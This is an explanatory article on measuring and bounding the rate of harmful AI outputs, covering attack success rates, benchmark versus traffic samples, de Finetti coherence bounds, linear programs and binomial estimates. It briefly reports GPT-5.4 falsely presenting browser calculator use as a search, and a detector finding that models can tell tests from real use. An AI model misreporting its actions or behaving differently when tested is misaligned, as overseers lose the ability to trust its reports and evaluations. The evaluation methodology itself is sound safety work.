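# Bounding the rate of harmful AI outputs when evaluation data are incomplete

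## What is the rate of harmful outputs, and why is the evidence for it incomplete?

An AI system's harm rate is the probability that a response it gives in real use is harmful, averaged over everything people ask and everything it might answer. Developers try to estimate this rate before they release a model. The expected number of harmful responses is the rate times the number of responses, so even a small rate can mean many incidents. At a rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion queries a day would give about a thousand harmful responses daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

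Nobody can observe the harm rate directly before release. Evaluators test only some of the inputs a system will receive and see only some of the outputs it could give. A judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) then labels each output harmful or harmless, sometimes incorrectly.

### A double average

A language model has no single fixed answer to a prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, draws a token, and repeats until the response is complete. The same prompt can therefore bring a refusal today and instructions for a crime tomorrow. Write $x$ for an input, meaning the prompt with any conversation before it, and $y$ for a complete response. The harm rate is

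$$H = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, h(x,y)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the deployment distribution, which gives how often input $x$ occurs in real use. The probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$ is $p(y \mid x)$, and the label $h(x,y)$ is 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The inner sum is the probability of a harmful response to input $x$, which Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call the query risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The outer sum averages the query risk over all inputs, weighting each input by $D(x)$.

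Consider an invented chatbot that receives only three kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Share of use | Chance that a response is harmful | Harmful responses per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Medical questions | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| Requests for help with fraud | 1% | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| All use | 100% | about 1 in 3,300 | 29.9 |

Fraud requests make up 1% of use and account for two thirds of the harm. If their share rose to 2% and the share of everyday questions fell by the same amount, the harm rate would rise to about 50 per 100,000 with no change in the model.

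The rate also depends on how the company deploys the model, so a harm rate applies to a model in a particular deployment. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model), Anthropic found that the models handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on its claude.ai site.

The label $h$ also reflects a decision to count a crude insult and a working bomb recipe equally, so developers usually compute a separate rate for each category of harm. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that the family's flagship model will violate the harassment policy about 8.6 times per 100,000 conversation turns and the sexual content policy about 70 times.

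### Three rates that differ for one model

The harm rate is measured per response, but many published evaluations report a different quantity. Some draw many responses to each prompt and report the share of prompts that yield at least one harmful response. Others report an attack success rate, which is common in tests where someone tries to break a model's safeguards. The attacker starts with a list of goals, such as obtaining a guide to building a phishing site, and the rate is the fraction of goals that a judge considers met. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts goals, not attacks. The rate rises when the attacker gets more attempts at each goal.

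If the invented chatbot gives one response to each of 100 different fraud requests, about 2 responses will be harmful. If it gives 100 responses to each, the rate per response is still 2%, but each request has an 87% chance of drawing at least one harmful response, so about 87 of the 100 requests count as yielding harm. If an attacker finds a rewording that raises the chance per response to 10% and can try 50 times per goal, the attack success rate is above 99%. In real use, about 0.03% of the same chatbot's responses are harmful.

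No general formula converts one of these rates into another, because the conversion depends on how the harm is spread over prompts. Suppose one chatbot always complies with 2 of the 100 fraud requests and never with the other 98, while a second complies with each of the 100 requests 2% of the time. Both have a 2% rate per response on these prompts. But after 100 responses to each prompt, the first chatbot has responded harmfully at least once to 2% of the prompts, and the second to about 87%.

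Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2 chat models. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under many sampling settings. The share of responses that were harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more likely). But the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with temperature, because more prompts moved from almost no chance of harm to a small one.

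The gap can be very wide in real models. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 plainly harmful requests, without trying to get around its safety training. When the model answered each request once, always picking its most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74.0% had drawn at least one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. The higher figures are a poor measure of how often harmful responses occur, because a request counts the same whether it drew one harmful response in 10,000 or thousands.

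Confusing the rates leads to bad comparisons. One paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for an established rival, but it used 392 responses per goal for its own attack and one for the rival. If a prompt has a 1% chance of harm per response, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%.

Sometimes the published numbers are not enough to determine the rate per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had drawn five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were harmful. If a single harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response.

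### What benchmarks, red-teaming and traffic samples supply

A benchmark scores every model on the same fixed list of prompts by the same fixed rule, which makes it convenient for tracking progress. Its compilers choose the test distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs, and they often favour hard cases on purpose. OpenAI builds one of its benchmarks from real conversations in which existing models responded badly. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.790 on that benchmark's harassment prompts, so about 21% of its responses were unsafe. For prompts broadly representative of ordinary traffic, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of responses comply with the harassment policy, so 0.0466% do not. The 21% figure is about 450 times the 0.0466% figure. Both can be right, because they average the same model's behaviour with different weights on the inputs.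 OpenAI warns that the error rates on its hard prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that bring out harmful behaviour, usually adjusting each attempt to earlier responses. Chouldechova and colleagues call a success an "existence proof" because it establishes that the system can produce the harmful output. A success may also expose a kind of failure that no one had thought to test for, but it does not measure how often users will encounter that failure.

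A campaign that finds nothing is harder to interpret because its attempts depend on one another. Kaur would count an expert's hundred probes, each building on the last, as one trial. Results also come in different units. In one test with adaptive attackers in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passes only if it withstands all *n* of the attacker's attempts. For another test in the card, on malicious instructions planted in material the model reads, OpenAI averages over single queries.

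A sample of real traffic gives the closest estimate of the harm rate, because its inputs come from the deployment distribution. An unreleased model has no traffic, so in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader then labelled the responses.

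Their study drew on about 1.3 million conversations, and its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that the same grader found after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while falsely presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the later rate was 35.2. The sample also left out business customers, programmers' direct access to the models, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. Even a sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

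### Three gaps in the evidence

The first gap is inputs that no one tested. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers type. But a model can respond differently even to a prompt that closely resembles a tested one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 innocent ways each, and the chance of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully went from roughly 1 in 8 million to 28%.

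A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked a detector model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

The second gap is the outputs that no one sampled. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible strings of 100 tokens, and an evaluator typically looks at only one or a few responses per prompt. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses that a single sampled refusal establishes only that this one response was safe. Two models that both refuse can still differ greatly in how much probability they give to harmful alternatives.

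The third gap is that the labels may be wrong. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 responses. Three general-purpose language models caught 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97%, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. On these responses, the classifier would overstate the number of harmful ones by about 17%, while the weakest judge would report a fifteenth of the true number.

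Human labels help only where people agree on what counts as harm. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a published set and concluded that answering one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They judged seven others borderline and two fine.

### Bounds and estimates

One way to deal with the gaps is to work out which harm rates remain possible. This approach goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as betting prices and called them coherent if no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Coherent bounds are the smallest and largest values of an unknown probability that are consistent with everything already assessed. Suppose the makers of the invented chatbot know how it handles everyday and medical questions, and know that 1% of requests concern fraud, but have never tested a fraud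 request. Known harm accounts for 9.9 of every 100,000 responses. The fraud requests could produce no harmful responses or only harmful ones, so the overall harm rate lies between about 0.01% and 1.01%.

The same reasoning applies to the other two gaps. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses found for a prompt. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, whatever the unseen responses contain. For imperfect judges, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses limits on the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful outputs it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless outputs it passes) to bound the rate of harmful outputs.

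Statistical estimation, the usual approach, treats the tests as a sample. The evaluator takes the share of responses that are harmful as the estimate and attaches a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. This can give a much narrower answer from modest data. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts with no harmful responses put the 95% upper limit at 0.57%. But the method requires an assumption about where the tests came from, usually that they are independent draws from the use in question. If the invented chatbot complied with every fraud request, so that its harm rate was 1.01%, and its makers tested it on 520 everyday questions, they would have a 99.5% chance of seeing no harm. They would then report an upper limit of 0.57%, below the true rate.

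## How does coherence turn partial knowledge into bounds?

The bounds on the invented chatbot's harm rate, about 0.01% and 1.01%, came from setting its one unknown number to its lowest and then its highest possible value. Most evaluations leave several unknowns that constrain one another, so bounding the harm rate takes a more systematic method, which de Finetti's theory provides. The theory starts with a test of whether a set of probabilities is consistent, and that test determines the exact range of values any other probability can still take.

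### Coherence as a condition on bets

In de Finetti's betting scheme, a ticket on an event pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a person's probability for the event is the price at which they would either buy or sell the ticket. Once they have named their prices, an opponent decides which tickets to trade, how many, and in which direction. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, writes the balance of the person who named the prices as

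$$\sum_j s_j\,(p_j - E_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is the price of ticket $j$, and $E_j$ is 1 if event $j$ happens and 0 otherwise. The stake $s_j$ is the number of tickets the opponent buys, and it is negative if the opponent sells. The prices are incoherent if some choice of stakes makes this sum negative in every possible case.

For example, let $H$ be the event that an output is harmful and $F$ the event that an automated judge flags it. Suppose an evaluator prices $H$ at 0.01 and the combined event "$H$ and $F$" at 0.015. Either price might pass on its own. But an opponent can buy a ticket on $H$ from the evaluator for 0.01 and sell the evaluator a ticket on "$H$ and $F$" for 0.015. The evaluator's balance is then:

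| Output | Prices of the two tickets | Payout on $H$ | Payout on "$H$ and $F$" | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | −0.005 | −1 | +1 | −0.005 |
| Harmful, not flagged | −0.005 | −1 | 0 | −1.005 |
| Harmless | −0.005 | 0 | 0 | −0.005 |

The evaluator is certain to lose at least 0.005 because the prices are inconsistent. Every output that is both harmful and flagged is also harmful, so an output cannot be more likely to be both harmful and flagged than to be harmful.

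In 1931 de Finetti showed that the ordinary rules of probability follow from coherence, the requirement that no combination of bets at the given prices loses for certain. For instance, if two events exclude each other, the price of a bet on "one or the other" must equal the sum of their separate prices. Otherwise an opponent could make a certain profit by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one. He also proved that prices are coherent exactly when at least one full probability distribution agrees with all of them, and the bounds depend on this result. Such a distribution assigns non-negative probabilities, adding up to 1, to every possible combination of the events. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) identifies the result with a central theorem of finance, which links the absence of risk-free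 profit to the existence of consistent prices for every future state of the market.

De Finetti thought that probabilities were only a person's degrees of belief. A harm rate is a share of outputs rather than a belief, but the same mathematics applies because shares are also non-negative and add up to 1. If a set of shares fails de Finetti's coherence test, no collection of outputs could have those shares.

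### From Boole's problem to the fundamental theorem

In 1854, the mathematician George Boole posed the underlying problem of finding an event's probability from the probabilities of other events connected with it. He already knew that the answer would usually be a pair of bounds, according to Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*. In his most efficient method, he treated the probability of each possible combination of events as an unknown, wrote down the equations and inequalities these unknowns had to satisfy, and eliminated the unknowns one by one. For two events with known probabilities, this method shows that the probability of at least one occurring is at least the larger of the two probabilities and at most their sum.

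De Finetti solved the problem for unconditional probabilities in 1930. According to *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017), he did not call the solution "the fundamental theorem" until his last major book, which appeared in English in 1974. Under the theorem, if a finite list of events has coherent probabilities, a further event may have any probability in a closed interval $[p', p'']$, including the endpoints, and none outside it.

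In outline, the proof starts with any two full distributions that agree with the given probabilities. Every mixture of the two also agrees with them, and varying the weights gives the new event every probability between the two values those distributions give it. The possible values therefore form an interval. It includes its endpoints because every constraint is either an equation or an inequality that permits equality.

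The given probabilities can narrow the interval to a single point, which determines the answer, or leave it at $[0, 1]$, which excludes nothing. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the middle of the interval to its ends. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) observes that de Finetti did not specify how to choose a value within the interval.

### The linear program

Boole's elimination becomes laborious with more than a few events, so linear programming, which software carries out routinely, replaces it. A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of each possible combination of events, and each assessment adds a constraint. Minimising and maximising the target probability gives its lower and upper bounds.

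With $H$ and $F$ there are four combinations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $q_1$ | $q_2$ |
| Harmless | $q_3$ | $q_4$ |

Suppose the judge flags 3% of outputs and a careful review shows that half of the flagged outputs are harmful. The constraints are

$$q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4=1,\qquad q_1+q_3=0.03,\qquad q_1=0.5\,(q_1+q_3),\qquad q_i\ge 0$$

and the target is $P(H)=q_1+q_2$. The second and third equations give $q_1=q_3=0.015$. The remaining 0.97 can be divided between $q_2$ and $q_4$ in any way. If all of it goes to harmless outputs, $P(H)$ is 0.015, and if all of it goes to harmful ones, $P(H)$ is 0.985. The wide interval reflects the fact that nobody has examined the 97% of outputs that the judge passed.

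Now suppose that at most 0.2% of the unflagged outputs are harmful, so $P(H \mid \text{not } F)\le 0.002$. Then $q_2$ is at most $0.002\times 0.97=0.00194$, and the upper bound falls from 0.985 to 0.01694. The lower bound stays at 0.015 because all the unflagged outputs could still be harmless.

Weaker information can also help. Lad, Dickey and Rahman (1990), in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, recast de Finetti's theorem as a computable linear program and extended it to accept bounds and orderings as inputs. An ordering says only that one probability is at least as large as another. The table shows what different additions do to the example:

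| What the evaluator knows | Lower bound on $P(H)$ | Upper bound on $P(H)$ |
|---|---|---|
| The judge flags 3% of outputs | 0 | 1 |
| Also, half of the flagged outputs are harmful | 0.015 | 0.985 |
| Both, and unflagged outputs are no likelier to be harmful than flagged ones | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| Both, and the judge flags at least as many harmful outputs as it misses | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Both, and at most 0.2% of unflagged outputs are harmful | 0.015 | 0.01694 |

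The third and fourth rows each add a comparison but no new number. The fourth lowers the upper bound to 3%, but it assumes that the judge catches at least half of all harmful outputs, which an evaluator would have to justify.

Walley and colleagues give a football example in which rough numbers also tighten bounds. Someone assigns a probability to each of the 27 possible sets of results in a three-team tournament. In some sets, the winner depends on goals scored or a random draw, so team X's chance of winning the tournament lies between 0.325 and 0.53. Adding loose bounds on X's chance in the five undecided cases, including bounds of 0 and 1 for one of them, narrows the range to between 0.3955 and 0.4945.

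### Conditional probabilities

The figure "half of the flagged outputs are harmful" is a conditional probability, $P(H \mid F)=0.5$. In betting terms, it is the price of a ticket on $H$ that is refunded if the judge does not flag the output. This probability is a ratio of two unknown quantities, so it is not linear in them. Multiplying both sides of $P(H \mid F)=c$ by $P(F)$ gives the linear equation $P(H \text{ and } F)=c\,P(F)$, or $(1-c)\,q_1-c\,q_3=0$ in the unknowns above. The same multiplication makes inequalities linear.

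The conversion can hide a contradiction when the condition might have probability zero. Suppose one reviewer reports that 60% of a model's outputs in some rare language are harmful, while another reports that 50% are harmless. The two figures add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. If $R$ is the event that an output is in that language, the converted equations together require $P(R)=1.1\,P(R)$. Setting $P(R)=0$ satisfies this, so the program runs without an error and assumes that the language never occurs.

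The ordinary test for a certain loss also fails to detect the contradiction, because every bet is called off if the output is in another language. Walley and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which checks whether some set of bets loses overall whenever at least one of them goes ahead. They also provide algorithms that handle conditions with probability zero. If the evaluator knows a positive lower bound on the condition's probability, adding that bound to the program is enough to reveal the contradiction.

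The target can also be a conditional probability, such as the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, $P(F \mid H)=q_1/(q_1+q_2)$. *A Generalization of the Fundamental Theorem of de Finetti* (Biazzo and Gilio, 1999) turns such a ratio into a linear target by rescaling the unknowns so that the denominator equals 1, with further steps for cases where the denominator could be zero. In the example, $q_1$ is 0.015 and $q_2$ is at most 0.00194, so the judge flags at least 88.5% of harmful outputs. Without the limit on unflagged harm, the lower bound would be 1.5%.

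### Bounds as combinations of bets

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the original. If the original has an optimal solution, the two programs have the same optimal value. Here, the original optimizes over probability distributions, and the dual optimizes over bets, with the stakes as its variables.

For the upper bound, the dual finds the cheapest combination of cash and bets, at the assessed prices, that pays at least as much as a ticket on $H$ in every case. In the flagged-output example, the combination consists of

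- 0.002 in cash
- 0.498 of a ticket on $F$, which costs $0.498\times 0.03=0.01494$
- a bet on $H$ at a price of 0.5 that goes ahead only if the judge flags the output
- a bet on $H$ at a price of 0.002 that goes ahead only if the judge does not flag it.

The last two cost nothing in advance, because the parties settle the price only if the bet goes ahead. The total cost is 0.01694, exactly the upper bound. The payoffs match those of a ticket on $H$:

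| Output | Cash | Ticket on $F$ | Bet if flagged | Bet if not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 0.002 | 0.498 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless, flagged | 0.002 | 0.498 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | +0.998 | 1 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | −0.002 | 0 |

If an evaluator accepts the assessments but prices $H$ at 0.02, an opponent can sell them a ticket on $H$ at that price and buy this combination from them for 0.01694. The evaluator then loses 0.00306 whatever the output is. The argument for the lower bound is simpler. A ticket on "$H$ and $F$" is worth 0.015 and never pays more than a ticket on $H$, so $H$ must be worth at least 0.015. The certain loss of 0.005 in the first example is the gap between this bound and the evaluator's price of 0.01.

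The dual lets anyone check the upper bound by adding up the four rows of the table, without trusting the software that found it. The stakes also show how sensitive the bound is to each input. The stake on $F$ is 0.498, so if the judge flagged 4% of outputs instead of 3%, with the other assessments unchanged, the upper bound would rise by 0.498 × 0.01, to 0.02192.

### When the inputs conflict

If no distribution satisfies all the constraints, the program is infeasible and there are no bounds to report. For instance, the two prices from the first example require $q_1=0.015$ and $q_1+q_2=0.01$, so $q_2$ would have to be −0.005. By de Finetti's theorem, a bet with a certain loss must then exist, and the evaluator can use the dual to find it. The assessments with non-zero stakes in that bet cannot all be right. When there are dozens of inputs, this narrows down which ones to recheck.

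Inputs are likely to conflict when they come from different months, different reviewers or an expert's guesses. Language models' own judgments can also conflict. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven frontier models for a probability and, in separate calls, for the parts needed to compute it. Potash found substantial inconsistency that persisted across rewordings in Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

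Walley and colleagues describe two automatic repairs. Both first write each assessment as a lower bound, so that a price of 0.01 for $H$ also means a probability of at least 0.99 for "not $H$". One repair then lowers the conflicting bounds by the smallest equal amount that removes the contradiction, and the other by the smallest equal percentage. In the example, the first repair moves both prices to 0.0125. The second moves them to about 0.0149, because the same percentage lowers 0.99 by far more than it lowers 0.015. The theory of coherence gives no reason to prefer either answer. If the evaluator can check which measurement was wrong, that is a better remedy.

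A program can be feasible even when its inputs are false. If the judge flags 5% of outputs but the program uses 3%, a feasible program will still produce bounds, and they may exclude the actual harm rate.

### Lower and upper previsions

De Finetti required a single price at which a person would both buy and sell. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling, and let the person decline any bet in between. Peter Walley developed the idea into a general theory in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda explains that the lower prevision of an uncertain quantity is the highest price a person will pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which they will sell it. For a ticket on an event, these are the event's lower and upper probabilities.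 When the lower and upper previsions are equal, their common value is de Finetti's prevision.

Miranda illustrates the theory with a contestant who draws a ball from an urn of unknown composition. He will pay up to €4,000 for a prize worth nothing if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and €9,000 if it is black. The host then offers a second prize, worth €2,000 if the ball is green, €3,000 if it is red and €4,000 if it is black. Whatever the colour, the second prize is worth at least €2,000 more than a fifth of the first. The contestant should therefore be willing to pay at least €2,000 plus a fifth of €4,000, or €2,800, for it.

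Walley called this inference natural extension. It gives the highest buying price that a person's existing prices already commit them to. This price equals the smallest expected value among the distributions that satisfy the stated bounds, so the linear program computes it. When the original assessments are exact and coherent, the result is the interval given by the fundamental theorem.

Walley's standard of coherence for bounds requires more than avoiding a certain loss. Suppose the evaluator in the flagged-output example adds that $P(H)$ is at most 0.05. This doesn't expose the evaluator to a certain loss, but it makes the set of assessments incoherent by Walley's standard, because the others already imply a tighter upper bound of 0.01694. Natural extension corrects this by replacing 0.05 with 0.01694.

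De Finetti was sceptical of treating such intervals as a new kind of probability. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, report an analogy that he and the statistician Leonard Savage drew in 1962. Someone who knows only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle can only bound its area, but the triangle still has a definite area. De Finetti held that a probability is likewise definite, even when the starting data only narrow it to an interval. This reading suits harm rates well, because a given model in a given deployment has one harm rate even when the evidence supports only bounds.

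De Finetti and Savage also argued that intervals lead to worse decisions. They imagined 100 tickets priced from 1 to 100, each paying 100 if an event happens, and another 100 against the event on the same terms. A person with a probability of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it. They argued that a person with an interval from 0.53 to 0.73 would buy only 53 and 27, and would end up with 90 less than the first person whether or not the event happened. Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that the loss comes from judging each ticket separately. Someone with an interval can compare whole bundles of tickets and reject any bundle that does worse than another in every case. This reply seems right, and it means bounds need a suitable decision rule before anyone can act on them.

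Two intervals also cannot be read independently. In the flagged-output example, harmful unflagged outputs make up between 0 and 0.00194 of the total, and harmless unflagged outputs between 0.96806 and 0.97. Both cannot be at their upper limits, because together they must make up exactly 0.97. An evaluator who wants the worst case for a sum, such as the total across several categories of harm, should make the sum the target of the program, because adding the separate upper bounds may give too high a figure.

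### How the program grows

The four unknowns in the example come from two events. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that $n$ events can produce up to $2^n$ combinations. Ten events therefore give up to 1,024 unknowns, 20 up to about a million, and 30 up to about a billion. Even when there are few assessments, using the dual does not avoid this growth, because its bets must cover every combination.

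Logical relations reduce the number of unknowns. If every output in one category also belongs to another, some combinations are impossible and need no unknown. Combinations can also share an unknown if no assessment or target distinguishes them. In one example from Walley and colleagues, five events could combine in 32 ways, but the six assessments distinguish only 20 cases. Symmetry can reduce the number much further. If 20 trials are exchangeable, so that only the number of harmful outputs matters and not their order, 21 unknowns replace about a million.

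For larger problems, column generation starts with a few combinations and adds others only when they would improve the result. If an evaluator stops it early, the interval may be too narrow, because the program has searched only some of the possible distributions. A suboptimal solution to the dual can only make the interval too wide, because any combination of bets that pays at least as much as a ticket on $H$ in every case gives a valid upper bound, even if a cheaper combination exists. For the same reason, leaving out some assessments can widen the interval but never wrongly narrow it.

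## How are failure rates usually estimated from tests?

Because coherent bounds are often wide, evaluators usually treat their tests as a sample and estimate the rate instead. The standard assumption is the binomial model. The evaluator runs $n$ tests, each test has the same probability $p$ of a harmful output, and no result changes the chances of another. The probability of exactly $k$ harmful outputs is then

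$$P(k \mid n,p)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If the evaluator draws each prompt at random from the deployment distribution and takes one response, every test has the same chance of harm before its prompt is drawn, even if some prompts are more dangerous than others. That chance is the harm rate. If the prompts come from somewhere else, $p$ is the harm rate for that source.

The obvious estimate of $p$ is the observed share, $\hat p = k/n$. Most published error margins come from the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The 95% margin is

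$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/n}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out this kind of analysis for language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the resulting error bars are usually far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The approximation is also unreliable for rare harms, even in large tests, because it needs a reasonable number of harmful outputs as well as a large $n$. If a test finds no harmful outputs, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, regardless of $n$.

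### Exact limits and the rule of three

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses the binomial formula directly. For a two-sided 95% interval, the upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer harmful outputs would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more would have that probability. Using 5% instead gives limits that each have 95% confidence on their own. If the binomial model holds, the two-sided interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. The share is usually somewhat higher because the number of harmful outputs must be a whole number, so the share cannot be exactly 95% at every rate.

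For 4 harmful results in 328 tests, the exact two-sided interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The bell-curve formula gives 0.03% to 2.41%, which is too low at both ends.

With no harmful outputs, the upper limit solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so

$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero harmful outputs in 520 tests give a one-sided upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174, and zero in 2,100 tests give a one-sided limit of 0.14%, or about one in 701. A two-sided interval for 520 tests has an upper limit of 0.71%, so a report should say which version it uses. A single harmful output in the 520 tests would raise the one-sided limit to 0.91%.

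When no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million tests without a failure.

### The Beta posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution over possible harm rates, and updates it with the results. The Beta distribution is convenient here. Its density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, which has the same form as the binomial probability, so a Beta$(a,b)$ prior and $k$ harmful outputs in $n$ tests give

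$$p \mid k \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

The updated distribution is the posterior. It supports a statement that a confidence interval does not, that the rate lies below some value with 95% probability, given the prior and the model. After 520 clean tests, three priors give:

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 0.19% | 0.57% |
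| Beta(½, ½), more weight near 0 and 1 | 0.10% | 0.37% |
| Beta(1, 999), mean of one in 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.20% |

The first prior happens to give almost the same limit as the exact method. The third has the same effect as adding 998 failure-free tests to the first. Unless the evaluator has evidence worth that many tests, the third prior's smaller limit comes from optimism. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for small evaluations, and these methods avoid the zero-width margin. But when the data contain no failures, the choice of prior can change the limit by a factor of three.

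### What a clean run proves

A test with no harmful outputs is unsurprising if harm is rare, even when the rate is too high to accept. Kaur tabulates the probability of such a result, $(1-p)^n$, for a range of harm rates $p$ and test sizes $n$. The rates are assumed rather than measured from any model, so the table shows only how a test of a given size would perform.

| True harm rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
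|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The 520-test column matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful prompts. A model that fails on an average of 1 in 100 such prompts would almost certainly fail at least one of the 520 tests, but a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 would pass them all more often than not.

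To measure how much a clean run should change an evaluator's mind, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first the model has an elevated harm rate $p_u$, and under the second it has an acceptable rate $p_s$, which Kaur usually sets at half of $p_u$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean run it is

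$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The new odds of the elevated rate are the prior odds multiplied by $\Lambda_0$, so a value near 1 means that the run provided almost no evidence. For 520 clean tests and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, which lowers a 50% prior probability of the elevated rate to about 43%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same run lowers that prior probability to about 7%.

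Kaur also asks when a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. For 520 tests, the two are equally strong at an elevated rate of 0.13%, and above that the clean run is stronger. This is limited reassurance, because over most of that higher range both results favor the acceptable rate. Above about 0.27%, one harmful output in 520 is evidence for the acceptable rate, because the evaluator would expect more at the elevated rate. With an elevated rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, a single harmful output lowers the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to about 13%.

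### From the cost of errors to a sample size

How small the likelihood ratio must be depends on the stakes. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing a model with the elevated rate divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when the odds of the elevated rate are at most $1/L$. If the odds before testing were $O_0$, the clean run must therefore satisfy

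$$\Lambda_0 \le \tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

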